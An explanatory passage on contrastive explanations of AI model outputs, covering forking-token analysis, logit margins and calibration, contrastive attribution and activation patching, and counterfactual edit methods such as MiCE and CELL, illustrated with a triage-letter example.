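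Sampling is not always worth the money. On short factual questions, *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared it with a confidence score computed from the first token of a single answer. The first-token score had an average *AUC* of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for sampling with grouping. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a short answer from a model that returns probabilities, it makes sense to start with the first token and sample only if the likely wordings overlap.

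### Where the answer was still open

Finding what a model nearly chose is harder when it reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for each of 198 difficult science questions. On the held-out questions, he examined samples whose answer differed from the model's most common answer to the same question. The typical logit difference between the chosen letter and the next best was still at least 20.4, which is odds of more than 700 million to one. Someone looking only at the logits for the answer letter would conclude that there was no serious alternative, even though the model had often chosen one in other samples.

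So we should look for the foil earlier in the text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for *forking tokens*, single tokens where a different choice would lead to a very different outcome. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state might first write the current year. Writing 2021 leads to the answer Queen Elizabeth, while writing 2024 leads to King Charles.

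The researchers started with one complete answer from the model. At every token, they listed up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent. For each alternative, they kept the text up to that point, inserted the alternative, and let the model finish the answer 30 times. A second model extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these by the token probabilities to estimate the chance of each final answer at each point in the text, then used a statistical test to look for places where those chances changed abruptly.

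They ran this on GPT-3.5 with 30 examples from each of seven tasks. At least one abrupt change occurred in 63 per cent of the examples that involved joining the last letters of four names, 43 per cent of the exam questions across many subjects, and none of the examples that involved tracking whether a coin was heads up.

One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but was born in 1967. Some forks were much less meaningful, such as one in a maths problem where the likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

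Each analysis took about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time. The estimates were also noisy, because with thirty samples a share near one half has a standard error of 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the movement in these shares was real rather than sampling noise. They used 100 exam questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, took 200 samples per alternative token, and generated 1.77 billion tokens.

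With that many samples, most of the small jumps disappeared. The probability of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly, except for sharp changes at a few forks. Since neighbouring positions mostly repeat the same information, the researchers could pool them between forks, which made sampling about four times as efficient without making the forks harder to locate. Testing only every sixteenth token largely misses the forks. All the questions were multiple choice, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for larger models or longer reasoning.

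Looking for tokens where the model spreads its probability over many options is an unreliable way to find answers it nearly chose, because often only the wording was open at those tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's".

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* describes a better method that also takes little compute. It interrupts the reasoning at line breaks with "So the final answer is", reads the probabilities for the next token, and looks for the step that changed them most. On one maths problem, ten positions chosen this way captured 3.6 times as much of the change in the model's chance of success as ten chosen by spread. The method was designed for training models, but it would suit a reviewer's tool too. Its weakness for that purpose is that the answer a model gives when interrupted may differ from the one it would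 have reached.

The reviewer can use a fork to find where the foil became unlikely. Suppose the triage model reasons before it labels our letter, and the share of continuations that end in "urgent" falls from 45 per cent to 5 per cent just after the model mentions "when convenient". That drop is a strong reason to examine the phrase, though the reasoning after it might also have affected the label.

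### What a narrow margin tells a reviewer

A reviewer who learns that the model nearly chose "urgent" will probably suspect a mistake, with some reason. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80. The lead over the runner-up can be a better guide than the top score alone, because anything that shifts every candidate's score equally leaves the lead unchanged. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this argument for the diagnosis of rare diseases.

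But in many errors, the model was not close to choosing the right answer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave finance questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then reworded, translated or otherwise altered each question and checked whether the answers stayed consistent. This test differs from the logit difference, but it also measures how easily the model could have answered otherwise. The odds of an error were about eight times higher when the answers were inconsistent. Still, 60 per cent of all the errors occurred when answers were highly consistent, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

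By their counts, a department that checked only the inconsistent answers would review about 10 per cent of the total and find 801 of the 2,014 errors. A third of the answers it checked would be wrong, compared with 6 per cent of those it did not check. That is a good use of limited time, but it would miss most of the errors.

A narrow margin is also more useful for identifying a hard case than for deciding which answer is right. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four measures of certainty on five reasoning models. For every model and measure, certainty was more useful for identifying the questions a model tended to get right than for identifying the correct answer among several attempts at one question. Bahuguna found the same pattern with his margins. Across all questions, correct samples had large margins slightly more often than wrong ones,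 but he could detect no difference within a single question. A logit difference of 0.14 is therefore a reason to read the letter carefully, but only a weak reason to change its label to "urgent".

How far to trust the number also depends on the model's training. A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Models that had only been through pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Their explanation is that pretraining penalises wrong probabilities, so a model that was regularly overconfident could easily improve its score by lowering its confidence.

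Later training often removes that pressure. Across three versions of the same Mistral model, calibration was fairly good after pretraining and after further training on example answers, but much worse after training the model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that one cause is the reward models used in such training, which often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

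Reasoning can cause the opposite error. When pretrained models worked through school maths problems step by step, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. A reviewer who took that narrow lead as a warning would mostly have been checking correct answers. The same margin can mean different things in two models, or in one model before and after an update. To learn what 0.14 means for its own system, the triage department would have to record the margin on past letters and count how often the label was wrong.

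## Tracing the difference between two outputs to the input and the model's parts

Once a reviewer has a foil, the most direct way to explain why the model chose the fact instead is *contrastive attribution*. This method divides the logit difference among the parts of the input, or the parts of the model, that produced it.

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "crow" and someone asks why it did not choose "magpie". In this invented example, three features contribute to the logits:

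| Feature | Score for "crow" | Score for "magpie" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Feathers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black plumage | 1.3 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.6 | +1.4 |

An ordinary attribution divides the 4.0 among the features and ranks the beak first. But the beak and the feathers support both options equally, like the swollen joints in the rheumatology letter, so they cancel out. The black plumage accounts for the whole lead of 1.4, or odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of "crow".

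Readers need all three columns to tell whether the model found evidence for the fact or against the foil, because the last column shows only the difference. The plumage raised "crow" by 1.3 and lowered "magpie" by 0.1, but the difference would also be 1.4 if it had raised "crow" by 0.1 and lowered "magpie" by 1.3.

The example also assumes that the features act separately. In a real network, black plumage might favour "crow" only when there is also a beak, and then there is no single correct way to divide the lead between the two features. A real network also doesn't come with a table of scores. The methods below assign the scores in different ways, and their results often differ.

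### The first methods

The method in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* works on classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Such a classifier turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each label has its own list of weights, and its logit is the sum of the text's numbers multiplied by the matching weights. If h is the text's vector and w the weights:

logit difference = h · (w for the fact − w for the foil)

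Suppose the text's vector is (2, 3), the fact's weights are (1, 1) and the foil's are (1, 0). The logits are then 5 and 2. The vector's first number adds 2 to both logits, so the fact's lead comes entirely from the second number. Jacovi and colleagues projected the vector onto the direction of the difference between the two lists of weights. This removes everything that contributes equally to both logits and keeps only what the final layer uses to separate the two labels.

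To connect this to the text, they masked words or erased a concept, such as gender, from the vector. They then measured how far the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and the foil fell. In the rheumatology letter, deleting "when convenient" reduces the share of "routine" from 53 to 46 per cent.

They tried this on a model that read short biographies and chose among 27 professions. Erasing gender had its largest effect, 0.80, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". The next largest was 0.23, for "professor" rather than "teacher". In the data, 9 per cent of the paralegals and 62 per cent of the attorneys were men. An ordinary attribution might have shown that gender mattered to the label "paralegal", but not that it mattered mostly for ruling out "attorney".

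The method applies only to the last layer, and the erasing step removes only information that a simple linear test can detect. Even if erasing a concept changes nothing, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer.

Yin and Neubig brought contrastive attribution to language models a year later. They adapted three existing ways of scoring words. *Erasure* blanks out a word and records how the output changes. The contrastive version subtracts the change in the foil's score from the change in the fact's:

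score = (drop in the fact's score) − (drop in the foil's score)

For "when convenient" in the rheumatology letter, this is 0.50 − 0.20, or 0.30. Erasure requires running the model again for every word, so it takes a lot of computation for long texts.

The other two methods use *gradients*, which measure how fast an output would change if we slightly changed the numbers that represent a word. *Gradient norm* adds up the sizes of these rates, ignoring their signs, so it shows that a word matters but not which option it favours. *Gradient × input* multiplies each rate by the number it belongs to and adds the results, which gives a positive or negative score. To make these methods contrastive, Yin and Neubig took the gradient of the difference between the fact's and the foil's scores.

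### Tests on grammar and on people

For some grammatical choices, we know which word ought to matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" rather than "herself". Yin and Neubig took sentences governed by five kinds of grammatical rule and checked how highly each method ranked the deciding word. For each sentence, a method scored 1 if it ranked that word first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and they averaged these scores over the sentences.

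Contrastive scores did better overall on both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model. For example, when GPT-2 had to match a pronoun to someone's gender, contrastive gradient × input scored 0.79 and the ordinary version scored 0.47. But even random rankings scored 0.72 on this task, because the sentences are so short.

Contrastive scores did worse than ordinary ones for some rules. When GPT-2 had to choose between a singular and a plural noun right after a word like "this" or "these", ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version 0.60. The ordinary version tended to pick the word just before the prediction, which was the right answer here. Contrastive scores generally had a larger advantage when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

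They also tested whether the scores help people predict a model's choice. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "black" and "green", and chose the one they thought GPT-2 had favoured. They gave 4,000 answers in all. The model was right in half of the examples, so participants couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

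| Explanation shown | Correct, all examples | Correct, when the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast raised overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a borderline significant gain (p = 0.05). When the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs to understand its output, participants did little better than chance with any of the explanations. They also found contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure, although it improved their accuracy only slightly.

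Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, checked how much the contrast matters when there are few labels. On two sentiment datasets with only positive and negative labels, the contrastive and ordinary attributions picked out almost exactly the same words. This makes sense because evidence for one of two labels is usually evidence against the other.

They then used biographies from five medical professions and asked people to highlight the words that explained each label. People highlighted about eight words when asked why someone was a surgeon, and four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. For one surgeon, people left out "medical degree" when given the foil. But the model's contrastive attributions matched both kinds of highlights about as well as its ordinary attributions did. This tested plausibility, since people's highlights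 don't show what the model used. Still, it suggests that a department with five labels would gain less from contrastive attribution than someone studying a model's choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

Both early methods are now mostly of historical interest. Later researchers still explained the logit difference, but they replaced the gradient and erasure scores with methods that trace that difference back through the network.

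### Dividing the lead among the model's parts

Modern language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an *MLP* processes each token's vector separately. The final vector is the sum of all these additions. Its product with the weights is therefore also a sum, with one term for each part:

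logit difference = sum over all parts of [what the part added · (w for the fact − w for the foil)]

A part that raises both options equally contributes zero. (The model also rescales the vector before the last step, and researchers usually treat that scale as fixed so that the terms still add up.)

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) used this sum to explain choices such as "has" rather than "have". They calculated what each attention block added to the lead, then estimated how much of that came from each input word. They needed the second step because, by the middle of the network, the vector for one word contains information from many others. Their scores matched the grammatical evidence more closely than Yin and Neubig's did, especially when the evidence was far from the verb.

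But the sum counts only what each part adds directly to the output. An early attention head may contribute almost nothing directly and still decide the matter by changing what a later head does. To find such effects, researchers intervene in the network with *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. An example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* goes as follows:

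1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the values of one part with the saved ones.
3. Record how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every part of interest.

Patching contrasts two prompts as well as two outputs, and the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are in English and about landmarks, so parts that detect the language or the topic have the same values in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. If the second prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment would find the parts that detect language.

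The direction of copying also matters. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Rome". Replacing the values of one head in the Colosseum run has no effect, because the other still produces "Rome", so a researcher who tests the heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Copying each head's values from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run would reveal both. If the model needs both heads together, only replacing values in the Colosseum run would reveal them one at a time. The choice of measure can also change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by changes in probability than by the logit difference.

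In the best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated why GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

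They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for large drops in the logit difference. Working backwards from the output, they found heads that copy a name into the answer, heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name, and heads that detect the repetition. In total they identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when the rest were switched off.

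If this account is right and the model chooses "Mary" because "John" appears twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent.

Even so, the explanation was incomplete. When they switched off all the main name-copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the 26-head version and the full model differently. For some groups, the gap between the two was almost as large as the original logit difference.

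### Why models fail on real tasks

Patching requires a second prompt that differs from the first only in the relevant detail. Such a prompt is easy to write for a sentence about Mary and John but hard to write for a referral letter or a long record of an AI agent's work. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a method that needs only the original prompt to models' mistakes on ordinary benchmarks.

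*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 2 got 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. When the process reaches the input, each token has a positive score if it favoured the fact and a negative one if it favoured the foil.

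Proportional sharing works for simple sums, but transformers also multiply values together. Tan and colleagues used a version called AttnLRP, which splits the relevance of a product equally between the two values. It also has special rules for other operations, so the scores don't add up exactly to the logit difference. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the model. Tan and colleagues also built *attribution graphs*, which show how relevance moves between tokens from layer to layer. These graphs take much more computing, so they developed a way to trace many links at once.

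The fact to be explained was the earliest token at which the model's answer went wrong. Four language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four chose the same token in 56 to 74 per cent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 per cent.

The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that would lead the model back to a correct answer. They looked first among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among those of a stronger model, and chose one by hand if necessary. They required that the model recover when they substituted the foil, and that the logit difference be more than 1, because running a model with less precise arithmetic can shift the difference by about 0.5.

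Most failures did not meet these conditions:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing short programs | 270 | 19.6% |

The most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable foil, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the obstacle was more often that the first wrong token couldn't be identified. These breakdowns are rough, because the published reasons for exclusion don't quite add up to the usable rates on three of the benchmarks. The threshold of 1 would also exclude our rheumatology letter, where the difference is 0.14. The study therefore covers clear preferences for a wrong token and provides little evidence about the near ties that make a reviewer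 ask about the runner-up.

On every benchmark except MATH, the scores for the input tokens alone were enough to suggest an explanation in most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. In one IFEval case, the user wanted a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against a comma, as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but it didn't in the smaller model.

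In other failures, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant. A programming task required the even digits between two numbers, a and b, regardless of which was larger. The model began its range with "a" instead of the smaller number. Based on the scores, this was partly due to an earlier "(a" in the prompt, which influenced a larger model much less.

Sometimes only the graph was informative. In one case, a user told the model to repeat a request word for word before answering it. The model repeated the request and should then have begun its answer with a pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions. The input scores showed strong support for both outputs. In the graph, support for the brackets pulled ahead at layer 16, but "First" gained more in the later layers and finished with a lead of 5.25.

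Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and chose 0 as the next digit when it should have chosen 1. The error arose in the model's internal arithmetic, not from any word in the problem, and Tan and colleagues think that explaining it would require tracing individual neurons. In another, most of the support for the wrong token came from the marker at the start of the text and from fixed tendencies inside the model. Tan and colleagues left such markers out when scaling their heat maps because the markers often receive very high scores regardless of the text. A heat map of the remaining words may therefore suggest that those words determined a choice they barely influenced.

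Interpreting the results also took judgement. Two people who independently classified the same IFEval failures by pattern agreed on 39 per cent of them. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 83 per cent of a set of EvalPlus cases. The results were fairly stable across foils. When the researchers tried three other plausible foils for each of 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

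They then ran larger models on the small model's IFEval failures. The larger models usually gave the correct token the higher logit, and the scores for the instruction's words now favoured it too. Part of this shift is expected, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so their total has to fall when the difference does. But the fall could have come anywhere in the prompt, so the change in the instruction's score is some evidence that the larger models were following the instruction.

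The largest model analysed had about 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internal values, so a hospital that uses a supplier's model through a programming interface could not apply the method without the supplier's help.

### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Checking that the scores add up to the logit difference isn't enough, because a method that always assigned the whole difference to the first word would pass.

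Grammar tests are stricter, but they assume that a model that gets the grammar right did so for the reason a grammarian would give. They also depend on a correct answer key. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that Ferrando and colleagues, in an earlier test, had marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the right subjects marked, Ferrando's method scored 0.81 on GPT-2 small, up from about 0.60 in the earlier test.

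Arras and colleagues built a new test from 29,000 real sentences and applied several methods to the logit difference between the singular and plural verb. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues' method | 87% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient × input | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 28% | 24% |

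Gradient × input, which Yin and Neubig had used, was no better than chance on GPT-2 small. The best method also depended on the model, and the researchers could not explain why. A supplier who says a method is faithful should therefore have tested it on the model in question.

Another approach is to plant evidence in the training text, so that we know what the model had to rely on. Jacovi and colleagues trained a model on text with artificial marker words that separated particular labels, then confirmed that their method ranked those words highest. However, a method that finds an obvious planted word may still miss subtler evidence.

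The most widely applicable test is to mask the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the output changes. Tan and colleagues did this for 60 failures, masking tokens in order of score until the model no longer preferred the mistake. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. It took 2.0 tokens with a related propagation method and 3.7 with a plain gradient method, which failed in about 3 per cent of cases.

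So masking about two well-chosen tokens is usually enough to change the model's answer, which is useful for repairing prompts. But it is a less complete test of a contrastive explanation, because the researchers counted a success whenever the model moved away from the wrong token, even if its new answer wasn't the foil. They also did not report how many randomly chosen tokens they would have had to mask to get the same result. A better check would mask the top-scoring words and record the logit difference between the fact and the foil, then do the same with random words. Even then, some of the change may occur because masked prompts may be unlike the training data.

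### When the decision is longer than one token

All these methods explain a choice between two single tokens. Suppose the triage model writes a sentence instead of a label, and we compare the replies "Book a routine appointment" and "Book an urgent appointment". They first differ at "a" and "an", so an attribution at that point would explain why the model wrote "a" rather than "an". That explains the clinical decision only if "a" reliably leads to "routine" and "an" to "urgent". But the model could also follow "a" with "same-day", which is an urgent appointment too.

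One solution is to score the whole reply. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the logarithm of a complete output's probability, which is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The paper does this for one output at a time, but subtracting the sum for the foil gives a contrastive version. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.54 and then "routine" 0.95, and gives "an" 0.45 and then "urgent" 0.99, the lead of the first reply is:

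ln(0.54 × 0.95) − ln(0.45 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

Measured at the articles alone, the lead would be 0.18. We can then divide the 0.14 among the words of the letter by erasing each one in turn and scoring both replies again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also scores each prompt token by its effect on the probability of a whole response. It compares the response's probability given the full prompt with the probability it would have if that token could be anything.

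This works for short replies. In longer ones, the sum includes every choice of wording, so two replies that recommend the same thing can have very different probabilities. A difference in probability between two paragraphs may therefore come more from their wording than from what they recommend.

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it, so an attribution at the label would probably point to the model's own sentences and not to the letter. The reviewer could instead apply the attribution at the token where "urgent" became unlikely, if there is one. But some errors build up over several steps, with no single token where the answer goes wrong. For these errors, Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or steps of reasoning, but leave that for future work.

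## Finding the smallest change of input that would have led to the alternative

A counterfactual search looks for a changed input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model outputs the foil. This shows the reviewer what would have reversed the fact's lead over the foil, whereas an attribution divides that lead among the parts of the input. Much of this work goes back to Wachter and colleagues (2017), who wrote about European data protection law in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an organisation to be able to explain a rejection to the person affected without describing how its model worked. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

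### Three ways to get a loan

Their method looks for the changed input x′ that minimises:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input x′, and y′ is the score we want. The first part penalises missing that score. The second part, d(x, x′), penalises large changes, since it is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much a miss matters compared with the distance. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

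Suppose a lender approves loans that score 0 or above on this rule:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.6 × late payments − 1.5

An applicant with an income of 40 and two late payments scores 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the lender refuses. The target y′ is 0. For now, only the income can change, and a rise of 10 counts as a distance of 1. With λ at 1, the search leaves the income unchanged, because even a small rise would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 10, the search raises the income by 12, which gives a score of −0.1. With λ at 100, it raises the income by 13.8, which gives a score of −0.01. As λ grows, the rise approaches 14.

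Changing the late payments works too, and which change is "smallest" depends on how we measure distance:

| Change | New score | Distance, raw units | Distance, income ÷ 10 | Distance, income ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 14 | 0.0 | 14 | 1.4 | **0.7** |
| No late payments | 0.5 | **2** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One fewer late payment, income up 2 | 0.0 | 3 | **1.2** | 1.1 |

The first distance adds the change in income, in thousands, to the change in payments. The other two divide the change in income by how much incomes typically vary between applicants, taken as 10 thousand in one and 20 thousand in the other. A different change is smallest under each distance, and the lender's rule doesn't determine which distance to use.

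Wachter and colleagues suggested a distance that divides each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of people's values from the median value, and adds up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a raw squared distance, a black student with a grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5 needed a grade average of 4.8 to get an average prediction. With the suggested distance, the student's grade average stayed at 2.4 and the exam score rose to 35.8.

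Both versions also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model was using race. The same model scored white students, but their explanations didn't mention race. The researchers warned that "counterfactuals describe only some of the dependencies" behind a decision, so a student whose explanation leaves out race cannot conclude that race made no difference.

### What was missing from the input

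Sometimes the reason for an output is something the input lacks. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows two terms from medicine. A *pertinent positive* is something in the input that is enough by itself to produce the output. A *pertinent negative* is something absent from the input that would have changed the output if it had been there. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The doctor diagnoses flu because the patient has no sputum or chills.

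To find pertinent negatives, their method searches for an addition to the input that minimises:

c × max(fact's score − best other score, −κ) + β × (size of the addition) + (its squared size) + γ × (how unrealistic the result is)

The first part is the fact's lead over its nearest rival after the addition. It stops falling once the rival leads by κ, so the search gains nothing from a larger lead. The next two parts keep the addition small and limited to a few features. The last part uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images rebuilds strange ones badly, so its error measures how strange an image is. The numbers c, β and γ set the balance between the parts.

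For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top. Adding it would have made the network classify the image as a 5. The search for a pertinent positive instead keeps as little of the image as possible while the network still classifies what remains as a 3.

The researchers also explained a network's ratings of 45 invoices for fraud risk. Experts accepted the pertinent negatives for 95 per cent of the invoices and the pertinent positives for 90 per cent, which is a test of plausibility. To test faithfulness, the researchers fed the changed inputs back into their networks. Every pertinent negative changed the label, and every pertinent positive kept it.

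The method contrasts the model's answer with the nearest other label, which may not be the reviewer's foil. One invoice was rated medium risk but was closer to high than to low, so its pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. That doesn't help a reviewer who wanted to know why the rating wasn't low.

The triage model's explanation for ruling out "urgent" was that the letter didn't mention any loss of function. Adding a loss of function to the letter didn't change the label, so it isn't a pertinent negative.

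### Editing a text until the label changes

A search can nudge an income up by small steps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, therefore trained a language model to write the edits. MiCE works on text classifiers as follows:

1. Hide the words that most influence the classifier in many example texts, and train the editor to fill the gaps when given the label. It learns which words go with which label.
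2. To explain a new decision, hide the most influential words in that text, give the editor the foil as the label, and have it fill the gaps in 15 ways.
3. Run the classifier on each version. Try hiding more or fewer words, up to 55 per cent, to find the smallest share that produces the foil.
4. If no version works, keep the three most promising and start again from those, for up to three rounds.

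The foil was the classifier's second most likely label.

| Task | Flip rate | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17% |
| Online posts, six topics | 99% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 92% | 33% |

Training the editor mainly made its edits smaller. An untrained editor still changed the label of almost every film review, but it had to edit 36 per cent of the words.

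Some edits exposed mistakes in a way that a list of important words might not. In one reading question, Mark goes up in George's plane once and then thanks him for "those two trips", joking that it was his first and his last. The classifier answered that Mark had gone up twice. When MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks" and adjusted the rest of the joke, the classifier chose "only once". This suggests the classifier had taken the joke literally.

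Another edit changed the classifier's label for a glowing film review from positive to negative by lowering the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and leaving the praise alone. Ross and colleagues also looked at 902 reviews that needed only small edits. When the foil was "negative", MiCE removed high ratings such as 10/10 and 8/10 much more often than their frequency would predict, so the classifier seems to have relied on numerical ratings in general.

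MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds for a review of 230 tokens, and it needs the classifier's gradients and a specially trained editor. Newer methods mostly replace that editor with a general-purpose language model. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the language model writes an edit and the classifier checks it. If the edit fails, the language model gets feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again. The process stops at the first success, because further rewriting can spoil an edit that works.

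On news articles sorted into four topics, iFlip with written critiques changed the label 90 per cent of the time when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the edits, compared with 42 to 64 per cent for three other methods based on language models. When iFlip edited the first sentence in pairs that a classifier had to compare, it changed the label 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 to 40 per cent for the other methods. These figures count any change of label, so they may overstate how often the classifier output the foil. The comparison also left out MiCE, so although iFlip is more convenient than MiCE, it may not be better. If the classifier is a language model, someone can also ask it to propose the edit, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026).

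### Editing a prompt until the reply changes

A chatbot's reply has no label to change, so in *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) had the user supply a score for how the new reply should differ from the original. One score measures how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, and another measures how much less helpful it is. The method looks for the fewest edits to the prompt that move the score past a chosen threshold. It only sends prompts and reads replies, so it doesn't need access to the model's internal values.

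In the simpler version, the program replaces each word or short phrase of the prompt in turn, using a second model to fill the gap, and sends every altered prompt to the language model. If no reply passes the threshold, it keeps the best altered prompt and repeats the process on the remaining words. A prompt of 20 words could take 210 replies (20 + 19 + … + 1), and a document of 400 words could take 80,200. The full version, CELL, therefore uses a fixed number of queries. It tries some new edits and some that build on earlier ones, drops the worst, and devotes more of its remaining queries to the rest.

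With Llama-3.1-8B, CELL found a prompt that made the reply sufficiently less helpful in 89 to 95 per cent of cases, and one that produced a contradictory reply in 58 to 71 per cent. Changing one prompt from right-wing conservatism to conservatism in general produced the opposite answer. Replacing pairs of words succeeded more often than replacing single words, but the edits were larger.

Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with directly asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the reply would contradict the original. CELL produced a contradiction in 75 to 85 per cent of cases, and the direct request did so in 12 to 15 per cent. Much of this gap may be due to the number of attempts, because CELL could try many edits against the model and the direct request allowed only one.

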